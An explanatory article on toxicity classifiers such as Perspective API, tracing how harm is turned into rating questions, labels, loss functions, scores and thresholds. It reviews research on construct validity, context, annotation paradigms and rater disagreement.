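# Toxicity scores and the harm they stand for: how labels, loss functions and classifiers diverge from their target

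## Toxicity classifiers and the steps between harm and score

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a numerical *score*, usually between 0 and 1. The higher the score, the more the text resembles comments that people have called rude, hateful or threatening. Website operators want these scores because hostile comments upset readers and drive some out of discussions, and because comments arrive faster than staff can read them. The most studied classifier is Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A newspaper's comment software sends Perspective a comment and gets scores back within moments. The service opened in 2017 and, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, will run until 31 December 2026.

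### Who uses the scores

Toxicity classifiers were first used for moderation. A site chooses a *threshold*, the score above which it treats a text as toxic, and decides what happens to texts above it. The Coral Project, which makes comment software for publishers, set a default threshold of 0.8 in its Perspective plug-in. The software warns the writer of a comment above that threshold and rejects the comment. Other sites leave the decision to a person. Jigsaw (2021) reported that a tool at the New York Times uses the scores to set priorities for moderators and to approve the comments most likely to pass, and that the paper opened about a third more articles to comments. The gaming platform FACEIT warned or banned players based on the score, but let them appeal to a human moderator. This comes close to what Conversation AI, the research group behind Perspective, had advised against in its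 early documentation because "the models make too many errors".

Social scientists use classifiers to study more text than people could read. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, trained one to detect personal attacks and ran it on 63 million comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. They found that in 2015 a comment from an anonymous user was six times as likely to be an attack as one from a registered user, but registered users wrote more than half of the attacks. Almost 9% of the attacks came from 34 people.

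Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew in *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that her team had built Perspective for conversations between people. Developers at Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic then began using it on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some developers score text before training a model on it and discard what scores high. Others give a finished model the beginnings of sentences and score its continuations.

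*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 83 compared its accuracy with that of other detectors, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to grade language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. So 140 papers used Perspective as a measuring instrument, well over the 83 that tested it.

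### Where Perspective came from

Perspective goes back to a meeting between the Conversation AI group and women targeted by Gamergate, a wave of online harassment, starting in 2014, against women who made or wrote about video games. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), which draws on interviews with several people from the project, traces the project's central diagnosis, that abuse silences people, to that meeting. The group could also point to a Pew survey in which 27% of American internet users reported holding back from posting something after they saw someone harassed. It was also encouraged by results from the game League of Legends, where 92% of players changed their behaviour after automatic warnings about abusive remarks.

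The training data came largely from Wikipedia and from newspapers. The Wikipedia data included the comments that Wulczyn and colleagues collected ratings for and another set of about 160,000 talk-page comments. According to Jigsaw's *Research*, some 5,000 crowd-workers (people who do small paid tasks online) rated this second set for toxicity. The New York Times shared 16 million comments that its moderators had handled since 2007. The paper had its own reason to help, since it had the staff to moderate comments on only about 10% of its articles, as Fortune (2017) reported a month before the launch.

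By 2021, Perspective had six scores in production, which Jigsaw calls attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. Toxicity is the main attribute and the one most users choose. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, which Hartmann and colleagues report as its peak. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists 18 supported languages.

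### From harm to score

A good deal happens between a person who suffers from a comment and the number that a moderator sees:

harm → construct → rating question → ratings → training target → loss → score → threshold → use

At several of these steps, something easy to get replaces something hard to get. The Wikipedia study illustrates this well because Wulczyn and colleagues published every step.

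*Harm* is a bad effect on people, such as distress, withdrawal from a discussion or, in the worst case, violence. Wulczyn and colleagues cite a Wikimedia Foundation survey in which 54% of those who had experienced harassment said they took less part afterwards in the project where it happened. Nobody can run a survey for each of 63 million comments, so the builders of a classifier start from a *construct*, an explicit definition of what they are going to measure. Wulczyn and colleagues chose personal attacks. Jigsaw chose toxicity, which it defines as comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make somebody leave the conversation. Both constructs use a kind of comment as a proxy for an effect on a person, and this leaves out part of the harm. The women at the Gamergate meeting had faced a campaign, and a definition that applies to one comment at a time cannot distinguish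 the first message in a campaign from the five-hundredth.

*Raters*, the people (or, in some recent work, language models) who label texts, judge the construct by answering a *rating question*. Wulczyn and colleagues asked, "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" They had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one on which raters agreed most. At least ten raters then labeled each of 115,737 comments. Fewer than 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to learn from, so the researchers took about two-thirds of their comments from users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, choosing comments written around the time of the block. Of those, 17% were attacks.

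These answers, called *ratings*, stand in for the construct. Rieder and Skop describe how raters for Perspective's toxicity score placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic" without seeing the conversation around it. A stranger's quick judgement of a comment may not be the same as the property that Jigsaw defined. The rater also has to guess whether the comment would make someone leave the conversation, and the data don't record whether anyone did.

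Ten ratings then have to become one *training target*, the number or class that the model learns to output for that comment. If seven of the ten raters see an attack, the target can be "attack" (the majority label) or 0.7 (the share). Wulczyn and colleagues tried both. The choice changes what the score means, because a model trained on majority labels estimates the chance that most raters would see an attack, while one trained on shares estimates the share who would.

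Training adjusts the model to reduce a *loss function*, which compares the model's output with the training target and returns a penalty. Wulczyn and colleagues used cross-entropy, which gives a large penalty when the model assigns little probability to the answer that raters chose. This penalty is another stand-in for what the builders want, which is few wrong decisions. It is easier to work with than a count of those decisions.

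After training, the model scores comments that no rater has read. Wulczyn and colleagues rightly call their model a surrogate for crowd-workers, because its score estimates what raters would have answered. Perspective's scores likewise indicate how likely a reader is to perceive the attribute in a comment. Rieder and Skop stress that these scores do not indicate severity. A mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a serious threat that half of readers take for a joke.

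The threshold turns scores into decisions, which can be wrong in two ways. A *false positive* is a text that the classifier wrongly treats as toxic, and a *false negative* is a toxic text that it misses. Wulczyn and colleagues set their threshold at 0.425, where the two errors are about equally common. In 10,000 random Wikipedia comments there are about 90 attacks. The classifier catches some 57 of them, misses 33, and flags 34 comments that most raters would not have called attacks. It wrongly flags only 0.34% of the innocent comments, but these outnumber the attacks by so much that more than a third of the flagged comments are innocent.

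Whether these errors are acceptable depends on the last step, *use*. Wulczyn and colleagues wanted to know how common attacks are, and for that purpose 33 misses and 34 false alarms nearly cancel out. They don't cancel out for a site that removes every comment that scores above the threshold, because it deletes 34 harmless comments and still leaves 33 attacks up. Use is also the step where people most easily start to treat the score as the harm itself. Jigsaw reported that FACEIT saw 20% fewer toxic messages after it began real-time moderation with Perspective, but that figure doesn't measure how the players fared.

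### Proxy labels

Ratings are one kind of *proxy label*, a recorded judgement or event that builders train on because they cannot observe the real target directly. Perspective also has eight experimental scores, including one for how likely a comment is to be rejected, that come from another kind of proxy label. The labels are tags that New York Times moderators attached to comments as part of their work, long before anyone planned to train a classifier on them. A former community editor at the paper told Rieder and Skop that most rejected comments carried a single tag, "inflammatory", and that the staff would have tagged more finely if they had known the tags would be used for training.

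The best-known example of a proxy label diverging from its target comes from medicine. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The program used the cost of a patient's treatment as the label for how much care the patient needed. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients, but health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, at the score that triggered automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8.

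### Three questions about a score

A classifier can reproduce its proxy labels faithfully, then, and still be wrong about the target. For toxicity there are three things to ask, and a good answer to one of them is no answer to the others:

- Does the model reproduce the ratings?
- Do the ratings capture the construct?
- Does the construct track harm?

In a hypothetical case, a woman posts in a neighbourhood forum, and a man she has never met replies, "Still walking home past the park on Tuesdays?" Ten raters who see only this reply take it for a friendly question, and all ten label it "not toxic". The classifier scores it 0.02, which closely matches the ratings. But the ratings don't reflect the toxicity they were meant to measure, because a stranger who lets a woman know that he knows her route is being unreasonable at the very least, and she may well leave the forum.

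Now suppose that women in this forum often get such messages and no longer leave over them. They post as before but take a different way home. The comment is then unlikely to make anyone leave, so a careful rater who sees the whole thread could put it outside Jigsaw's definition, even though the women are as frightened as ever. The construct no longer matches the harm. More ratings of the same kind would not help in either case. Showing raters the thread might help if the woman leaves, but if she stays and is afraid, the definition has to change.

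Most published accuracy figures measure only how well the model reproduces the ratings. The usual one is *ROC AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one; guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Wulczyn and colleagues took 8,000 comments with twenty ratings each, treated the majority view of ten raters as the truth, and compared how well the model and groups drawn from the other ten raters predicted it. The model's AUC was 0.972, compared with 0.955 for three pooled raters, 0.971 for five and 0.985 for ten. On a second measure, which compares the ranking of comments with the share of raters who saw an attack, the model fell between three raters and five, and the researchers claimed only that it is as good as three.

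That is solid evidence about raters. Crowd-workers supplied both the judgments the model was compared with and the labels used to score it, so if they all misread a comment in the same way, the model gets credit for misreading it too. Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledged that they knew little about their 4,053 raters, whose idea of a personal attack might differ from that of Wikipedia's own editors. The raters also didn't agree especially well among themselves. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

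Hartmann and colleagues explain why testing the classifier on somebody else's labelled data usually doesn't solve the problem. If the other dataset has labels for hate speech or offensive language, a good result shows that Perspective's scores lie close to that construct. If it has labels for toxicity, they usually come from the same rating scheme that produced Perspective's training data, so a good result shows that the scores match the scheme. Testing whether the construct tracks harm would require finding out what happened to the people who read the comments. Wulczyn and colleagues left that for later work, listing the effect of a personal attack on a user's future contributions as their first open question.

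## Defining the harm and wording the rating question

Suppose a newspaper's editors notice that fewer women comment on its articles than a few years ago, and they suspect abuse is the reason. Crowd-workers rating comments in a few seconds each need a question with fixed answers, and each decision the editors make in turning their suspicion into that question changes what their classifier will measure.

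### Concept, construct and instrument

Hartmann and colleagues assess Perspective using a scheme that social scientists have for such decisions. They draw on the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001) and on Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach (2021), who applied ideas about measurement to algorithms. The scheme starts with a *concept*, a broad notion, such as abuse, that people understand in different ways. Researchers turn the concept into a construct by writing down which of its meanings they want to measure, then build an *instrument* to measure it. For a toxicity classifier, the instrument includes the rating question, the answer options, the examples that raters study beforehand, the parts of the conversation they can see, and the model trained on their answers.

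Both steps can go wrong, and checking them takes different evidence. A construct needs *content validity*, which means it covers the parts of the concept that matter and nothing else. The newspaper's definition would lack it if it covered insults but left out unwanted sexual remarks. An instrument needs *convergent validity*, which means its results agree with other good measures of the same construct, and *discriminant validity*, which means its results don't follow something the construct excludes, such as a rater's dislike of an opinion. *Predictive validity* tests both steps together. If the construct is about driving people away, readers should be more likely to stop commenting after reading comments with high scores.

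Raters should also give consistent answers. This property, *reliability*, is much easier to get than validity. If the newspaper asked whether a comment contains the word "bitch", its raters would rarely disagree, but the editors would learn little about why women leave.

### Two versions of one definition

In Perspective API's *How it Works*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". In the rater instructions that Rieder and Skop quote, a comment is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion" or stop sharing their views. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions join the conditions with "or", where the public definition uses "and".

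On a cycling forum where the regulars know each other, one of them might write, "You absolute muppet, you've put the derailleur on backwards again. Send me a photo and I'll talk you through it." The comment is rude, but nobody will leave over it, so it meets only one of the two conditions in the public definition of toxicity. Raters following their instructions would still label it toxic, because those instructions require only rudeness.

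The raters' version covers every comment that the public version does and more, because it requires only one of the two conditions rather than both. A classifier trained on these ratings will flag some rude comments that drive nobody away. Someone who knows only the public definition will overestimate how many flagged comments damage a discussion. The size of the error depends on how often rude comments make people leave, and researchers disagree about how often that happens.

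It also isn't clear who is supposed to leave. *How it Works* uses "someone", and the raters' instructions use "a user". *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) quotes the definition with "may make you leave a discussion". Raters who read "you" can consult their own feelings, but raters who read "someone" have to predict what strangers will do, and the right answer then depends on how many people read the comment. Suppose each reader independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving over a comment. If a thousand people read it, the chance that at least one leaves is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The same comment can therefore be likely to make someone leave a popular discussion but not an obscure one. Perspective's raters couldn't know the size of the audience.

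In all these versions, the rater predicts a reaction to the comment. Nobody reports having been harmed, and the person the comment attacks has no input at any stage.

Jigsaw gave the raters eight examples for orientation. In Civil Comments, a public collection of about two million rated comments that Jigsaw's researchers helped to publish, the four-point scale ran "very toxic", "toxic", "unsure" and "not toxic". A rater who picks "unsure" is reporting their own uncertainty and may be torn between "not toxic" and "very toxic", so the four answers don't rank comments by severity.

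The raters also answered five yes-or-no questions about each comment: whether it was profane or obscene, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening, or an attack on somebody's identity. Jigsaw trained a separate model on the answers to each question. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw defines each of these attributes in one sentence and does not explain how they differ, how they relate to toxicity, or whether together they cover all of it. Still, the narrower questions require less guessing, because it is usually easier to decide whether a comment contains a threat than whether it will make a stranger leave the discussion.

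### Toxicity, hate speech and incivility

Toxicity is closely related to hate speech and incivility. *Hate speech* attacks people for a protected characteristic, such as their religion or ethnicity. *Incivility*, which political scientists often study, has at least two meanings. One is rudeness towards a person. *We Should Not Get Rid of Incivility Online* (Masullo Chen, Muddiman and colleagues, 2019) describes another, a breach of the norms of public life, which includes politicians' failure to compromise. A senator who courteously refuses to negotiate is uncivil only in this second sense, and the wording of the refusal contains nothing for a toxicity classifier to detect.

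Three invented comments show how the constructs differ. The incivility column follows a rubric from *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025), which covers insults, contempt, derogatory labels and profanity, including profanity used only for emphasis.

| Comment | Toxic (Jigsaw's public wording) | Hate speech | Uncivil in tone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fuck me, what a goal!" | No | No | Mildly |
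| "You're a clueless idiot, Dave." | If it is likely to drive Dave or others away | No | Yes |
| "Perhaps Muslim families would be happier in another town." | Yes | Yes | No |

Measuring toxicity suits a site that wants to keep people talking, because toxicity covers hostility towards anybody, for any reason. Measuring hate speech suits a platform whose rules protect particular groups, and the category can include attacks in polite language. Measuring incivility suits research on how politicians treat each other, provided the researchers decide which kind they mean. Masullo Chen and colleagues warn that much of the research on incivility takes for granted that it is bad.

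Problems arise when researchers define one construct and measure another. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) quotes Jigsaw's definition and finds it reasonable to assume that the toxicity classifier picks up political incivility. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) makes the same substitution, but calls toxicity a proxy and suggests that later studies measure incivility directly. Hartmann and colleagues are more critical of studies that don't mention the substitution. One of their examples is *Incivility Is Rising Among American Politicians on Twitter* (2022), in which Frimer, Aujla and colleagues ran a classifier on all 1.3 million tweets by members of Congress since 2009 and found a 23% rise in incivility over a decade.

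Bryan Gervais, Connor Dye and Amber Chin (2025) tested the assumption in *Incivility or invalidity?* They compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with people's judgements of which tweets were uncivil. The best F1 that Perspective reached at any threshold was 0.33, according to Hartmann and colleagues. F1 combines two shares. *Precision* is the share of flagged tweets that really are uncivil, and *recall* is the share of uncivil tweets that the classifier flags:

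F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 of 1. A classifier gets 0.33 if, for example, its precision and recall are both a third, so that two out of three flags are wrong and it misses two out of three uncivil tweets. How bad this is depends on how common uncivil tweets are. If they make up a fifth of the sample, flagging every tweet also gives an F1 of 0.33, with a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1. If they make up 2%, flagging every tweet gives only 0.04, much lower than Perspective's score.

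Perspective does better when people judge tweets by its own definition of toxicity. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, crowd-workers used that definition to label randomly selected tweets, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.63 and a ROC AUC of 0.86. The tweets were different, and the share of positive cases probably was too, so the gap between 0.63 and 0.33 doesn't cleanly measure the effect of changing the definition. But it is consistent with the view that a good part of the problem lies in the definition.

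This matters less for the 23% rise than one might think, at least on the question of definition. Frimer and colleagues defined uncivil content as language that observers typically find rude or disrespectful, according to *American Politicians Have Become Less Civil on Twitter Over Time*, a summary from SPSP, a society of social psychologists. That is close to what Perspective's raters labelled, since rudeness was enough for them to rate a comment as toxic.

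The classifier's errors are a bigger worry. If a classifier catches half of all uncivil tweets and wrongly flags 10% of civil ones, a rise in the true share of uncivil tweets from 10% to 15% lifts the flagged share only from 14% to 16%. If the true share stays at 10%, but politicians turn to angrier subjects and the classifier begins to flag 12% of civil tweets, the flagged share rises to 15.8% although nobody has become less civil. Tweets about Donald Trump accounted for much of the rise that Frimer and colleagues found, so a change of subject may well have played a part. Hand-coding a sample of early and late tweets would help to separate a real rise in incivility from a change in the classifier's errors.

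Using a second instrument also helps, because a result that appears with both is less likely to come from a quirk of either. Motte studied offensive tweets by members of Congress from June 2017 to December 2022, using Perspective as the main measure and adding a language model with a custom definition that excludes respectful criticism.

### Measuring how bad a comment is

A yes-or-no question puts an eye-roll in the same class as a death threat if raters say yes to both. Perspective's score doesn't indicate severity, so it doesn't separate them either. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes a test of this on American political television. Raters read 51 transcripts from PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show and Hannity, picked out passages that seemed especially civil or uncivil, and placed them on ten-point scales such as "polite/rude" and "calm/agitated". Perspective was not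 sensitive enough to distinguish levels of incivility at the milder end.

*Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* builds severity into its rating question. A language model, GPT-4.1, scores each politician's tweet from 0 (civil) to 3. Under the prompt's rules, the model must go by the worst thing in the tweet, ignore whether the claim is true, give 0 to anything it can't evaluate, and pick the lower of two scores when unsure. It isn't given the politician's party or country. Picking the lower score will make politicians look somewhat more civil than they are. This affects claims about how much incivility there is more than claims about its growth, as long as doubtful tweets don't become more common.

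Four levels are still coarse, and nothing guarantees that the step from 0 to 1 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. The Measuring Hate Speech scale, which Chris Kennedy and colleagues presented in 2020, is an attempt to solve this. Raters answer several graded questions about a comment, and a statistical model turns the answers into one position on a continuous scale. The technique is called faceted Rasch measurement. In its simplest form, with yes-or-no questions, it assumes that

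log-odds of a "yes" = hatefulness of the comment − difficulty of the question − reluctance of the rater

A comment might have a hatefulness of 2. A question about insults might have a difficulty of 0, because people readily say yes to it, and a question about calls for violence might have a difficulty of 3. An average rater, with a reluctance of 0, says yes to the first with a probability of 88% and to the second with a probability of 27%. For a more reluctant rater, at 1, the probabilities are 73% and 12%. The model estimates all three quantities together from many such answers, so a comment doesn't look harmless merely because it went to reluctant raters. This method requires more questions per comment and makes the strong assumption that insults, dehumanisation and calls for violence all lie along a single line.

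*Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020) avoids that assumption. Its raters judged whether a comment belonged in a healthy conversation, and separately whether it was hostile, antagonistic, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic or an unfair generalisation. A condescending comment can be polite, so a rater looking for rudeness may miss it. These questions are probably more useful than Jigsaw's for a site that wants better discussions, but they are a poor way to look for threats.

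### Definitions set by a community

All these constructs come from researchers or companies. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) started instead from the people affected. Their study covers AI-generated images, not text, but it is an unusually full example of building a definition this way. Researchers with long-standing ties to two communities, people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision, looked through generated images for recurring problems. They listed six for each community and revised the lists with two disability organisations. The list for people with dwarfism includes images that show adults as children or fantasy characters, and the list for blind people includes unrealistic eyes and canes held the wrong way.

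Five experts then applied the lists to 2,400 images of everyday scenes, all of which had passed existing safety classifiers. They found at least one listed problem in 32% of the images of blind people and 38% of those of people with dwarfism. A general definition of harmful images, with categories such as violence and sexual content, does not cover problems such as drawing an adult with dwarfism as a garden gnome.

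Xu and colleagues call these images harmful on the basis of expert judgement under a written list. They didn't show the images to members of the two communities, partly to spare them, and didn't measure any effect on them. So the study has strong content validity but leaves open how much harm the images do. It also shows that a good definition isn't enough for a good classifier. When the researchers gave existing models only the new lists, the models did worse than random guessing. With some worked examples, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.50 for one community and 0.78 for the other. Each community also needs its own list, which someone has to revise as the image models change.

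### What the rater can see

Even with a settled definition, raters may give different answers if they see more of the conversation. *Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from Wikipedia's talk pages in which context makes a comment look worse or better. The remark "Pigs Are People Too" looks harmless on its own, but it follows a question about whether a user is a lesbian. Another comment contains the words "Burn a gay?", which look vile out of context. Its writer was replying to someone who feared that people might misread a flame on a gay pride emblem, and was asking what the misreading would be.

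To find out how often this happens, Pavlopoulos and colleagues drew 20,000 random comments from the talk pages. Raters saw half of the comments on their own and the other half with the discussion title and the preceding comment. They judged 59 comments (0.6%) toxic without context and 151 (1.5%) with it.

The two conditions had different comments. Both sets were random and large, so chance would hardly produce such a gap, but we can't tell which comments changed, or how many became less toxic in context while others became more so. Pavlopoulos and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment, in which two separate groups rated the same 250 comments. Context changed 13 labels (5.2%), nine from non-toxic to toxic and four from toxic to non-toxic.

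This smaller result is shakier. Each label came from only three raters, and two groups of three would disagree about some comments even if they saw the same thing. The experiment did not measure how often that happens. The paper reports a statistically significant rise, but if labels were equally likely to flip either way, nine or more of the 13 would go up about 13% of the time. The researchers also asked the raters with context whether the preceding comment was more, less or equally toxic, because raters in trials had tended to ignore the earlier comments. That question may have made them more alert to hostility.

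Without any context, raters called 4.4% of the comments toxic in the small experiment and 0.6% in the large one, although both experiments sampled comments at random from the same talk pages. The small experiment had 23 raters in this condition and the large one had 286. Whatever caused this difference changed the share of comments rated toxic more than context did.

*A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* supports the general finding. In its controlled experiments, raters also judged more samples toxic when they had context. The benefit for classifiers is less clear. Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several models with access to the preceding comment and found no evidence that they did better than models without it. They suspect that context mattered for too few comments in their data, which is plausible if the share is around one in twenty.

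For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) deliberately collected such comments from Reddit discussions in six languages about fifteen major events, including the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Native speakers rated almost 3,000 comments, and GPT-4o labelled another 125,000 for training. The raters saw the original post and a chain of replies, usually about five, with one comment highlighted. They first decided whether the highlighted comment might be "potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative toward a group or individual", and whether it was a reasoned reply to the previous comment.

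For comments that needed a closer look, the raters then described what the comment implies: whom it is about, whether it attributes a situation, a quality or a behaviour to them, whether this is good or bad, and whether it lies in the future. Researchers with a narrower or wider definition of toxicity can rebuild it from these answers. A threat, for example, is an intention to put someone in a bad situation in the future. If the raters had only labelled comments "toxic", anyone reusing the ratings would have to accept the original definition.

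*ToxiREX* does not test how much context changes the ratings, because nobody rated the comments without it. It also substitutes hate speech for toxicity in choosing which discussions to rate. Schouten and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the likely toxic ones, about 10% of the total, but the prompt asked whether a comment was hate speech. A discussion full of personal insults unrelated to anyone's group could have been filtered out before a rater saw it.

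### Asking for beliefs or enforcing a rule

Raters who see the same text and definition can still disagree, and the builders of a classifier have to decide whether they want that disagreement. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways to set up the work. In *descriptive* labelling, raters give their own views, as in an opinion survey. Researchers need this kind when they want to know what different people find hateful. A platform that has to enforce its published policy needs *prescriptive* labelling, in which raters apply one written rule even if they disagree with it.

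Röttger and colleagues showed the difference in an experiment with 60 raters and 200 tweets. They asked one group, "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" They asked another group, "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and gave them detailed guidelines. A control group got the second question with only a short definition.

| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
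| Personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance and is interpreted like Krippendorff's alpha, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance. It can be low even when raters agree on three tweets out of four. Judging from the numbers, raters in the first group would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance, because one of the two answers was much more common.

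The raters in the control group had a definition, but they disagreed as much as raters who had none. They also tended to disagree about the same tweets, so they were probably falling back on their own views. Jigsaw's raters for Perspective had a one-sentence definition and eight examples, which is closer to what the control group had than to the detailed guidelines. Their ratings are therefore likely to contain a good deal of personal opinion, even though Jigsaw presents the result as a single definition of toxicity. Röttger and colleagues think this middle ground is the worst choice, because the resulting data are neither a proper survey of people's beliefs nor a consistent application of one belief.

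It is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from a careless click in descriptive ratings. Pachinger, Planitzer and colleagues (2025) had 1,983 posts from one of Jigsaw's datasets rated again and found that five ratings per post help to distinguish the two. Prescriptive ratings depend on a rule, so whoever writes the rule decides whose view counts.

Hou (2024) wrote such a rule for toxicity in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*. A tweet is toxic only if it is both aimed at other people and aggressive. Raters score aggression from a list, in which a slur or an insult earns one point and a rhetorical question or a command earns half a point. A tweet in which someone swears about their own bad luck is therefore not toxic, and neither is one in which a speaker of African American English uses a word in a friendly sense that outsiders take for an insult. Two raters who followed the rule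 agreed on 92.5% of 400 tweets, compared with 76.5% for two raters without it.

Four raters are very few, and the two pairs weren't evenly matched. Both people who used the rule were trained linguistics students, while one of the two who worked without it studied marketing. The rule also misses veiled or ironic attacks by design, because it treats them as not aimed at anyone. Hou found that raters with the rule and raters without it agreed on only 66% to 76% of the tweets, so the rule changed the label of about a quarter to a third of them. A platform that adopted the rule would get more consistent labels, but it would need to be sure it prefers them.

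## Choosing raters and combining their ratings

Most toxicity datasets rely on crowd-workers, with three to ten people rating each comment. These raters often disagree, but the classifier usually learns a single target for each comment. Two teams can therefore use the same definition and comments but train different classifiers, because they chose different raters or combined the ratings differently.

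### How much raters disagree

For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), Kumar, Kelley and colleagues recruited 17,280 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic", and answered questions about themselves. Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments. The participants were not representative of the country. Among them, 40% were between 25 and 34, only 3% were 65 or older, and liberals outnumbered conservatives by 40% to 27%.

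The five raters disagreed on 85% of the comments, but even a single "slightly toxic" among four "not at all toxic" counted as disagreement. The researchers had also deliberately chosen comments that are hard to judge. Half of the sample had Perspective scores between 0.5 and 0.8, the range where raters in a pilot had agreed least. Only 7.5% of the comments received answers about as far apart as four "not at all toxic" and one "extremely toxic".

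Raters agreed even less about the type of toxicity. When all five found a comment toxic, they chose the same set of categories, such as insult, threat or profanity, only 0.4% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. Of the comments that scored 0.9 or higher, only about half had a median rating of "moderately toxic" or worse. The different scales probably account for part of this gap. Jigsaw's raters had no "slightly toxic" option, so they may have called some comments toxic that these participants rated "slightly toxic". Swearing accounts for another part. Of the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82 contained profanity that the participants didn't mind. "Holy shit, you are perfect!" scored 0.83, but all of its raters found it not at all toxic.

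### Identity, experience and belief

Some of the disagreement follows from who the raters are. LGBTQ+ participants' odds of rating a comment at least moderately toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants, with the other recorded traits held constant. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no. If a participant who isn't LGBTQ+ would rate 20% of the comments at least moderately toxic, their odds are 0.25. An LGBTQ+ participant with the same other traits would have odds of 0.41, which corresponds to 29% of the comments.

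People who had been targets of toxic content also had higher odds (1.48 times), and so did parents (1.33). The largest ratio, 1.84, was for people to whom religion is very important, compared with those to whom it isn't important. Participants who had seen others attacked had lower odds (0.78), perhaps because they had got used to it. Participants answered the questions about past harassment after rating the comments, so the comments may have affected their answers. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority made little difference (1.13), and gender made no significant difference.

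These ratios are averages over all sorts of comments, so they don't show whether people judge comments about their own group differently. Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw investigated this in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). They formed three pools of American raters: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. A third of the comments were chosen because they mentioned African Americans and a third because they mentioned LGBTQ people.

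On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool, and the latter difference wasn't statistically significant. But on about 12% of the comments, the control pool's average rating differed from that of each of the other two pools by at least one point on the four-point scale. These differences ran in both directions, so they largely cancelled out across all the comments.

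The averages conceal that the two groups of raters disagreed in both directions on the comments with the biggest gaps. One writer sarcastically wrote that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". All five control raters called this toxic, but none of the African American raters did. Another writer pointed out, with a "Jus' sayin'", that a news story had not mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, but none of the control raters did.

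Some of the 12% must be due to chance, because two groups of five people from the same population will sometimes differ by a full point. If individual answers to a comment have a standard deviation of one point, this happens more than one time in ten. A second control pool would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the raters' identity. Goyal and colleagues found that 71% of the comments with large gaps mentioned an identity group, compared with about half of the comments with no gap. This would be expected if the raters' identity matters, but such comments may also be more contentious for everyone.

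A rater's beliefs may matter more than their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 short posts: five anti-Black, five in African American English and five containing swearwords. The participants also filled in questionnaires about their values, one of which measured racist beliefs, meaning the denial of racial inequality or resentment towards minorities. The higher raters scored on it, the less racist they found the anti-Black posts. The correlation was −0.57, so this score accounts for about a third of the variation between raters. More conservative raters also found these posts less racist, with a correlation of −0.44. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts, and differed only slightly in how offensive they found them (3.85 and 3.59 out of 5).

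The link with racist beliefs comes partly from the choice of posts. One of the five was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", which somebody who thinks that minorities get unfair advantages will probably see as a statement of fact. But in any dataset of political comments, raters who share a writer's view are less likely to notice an attack. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, had similar results. Sap and colleagues also found that people with traditional values took more offence at swearing, so a pool of raters can be strict about one kind of comment and lenient about another.

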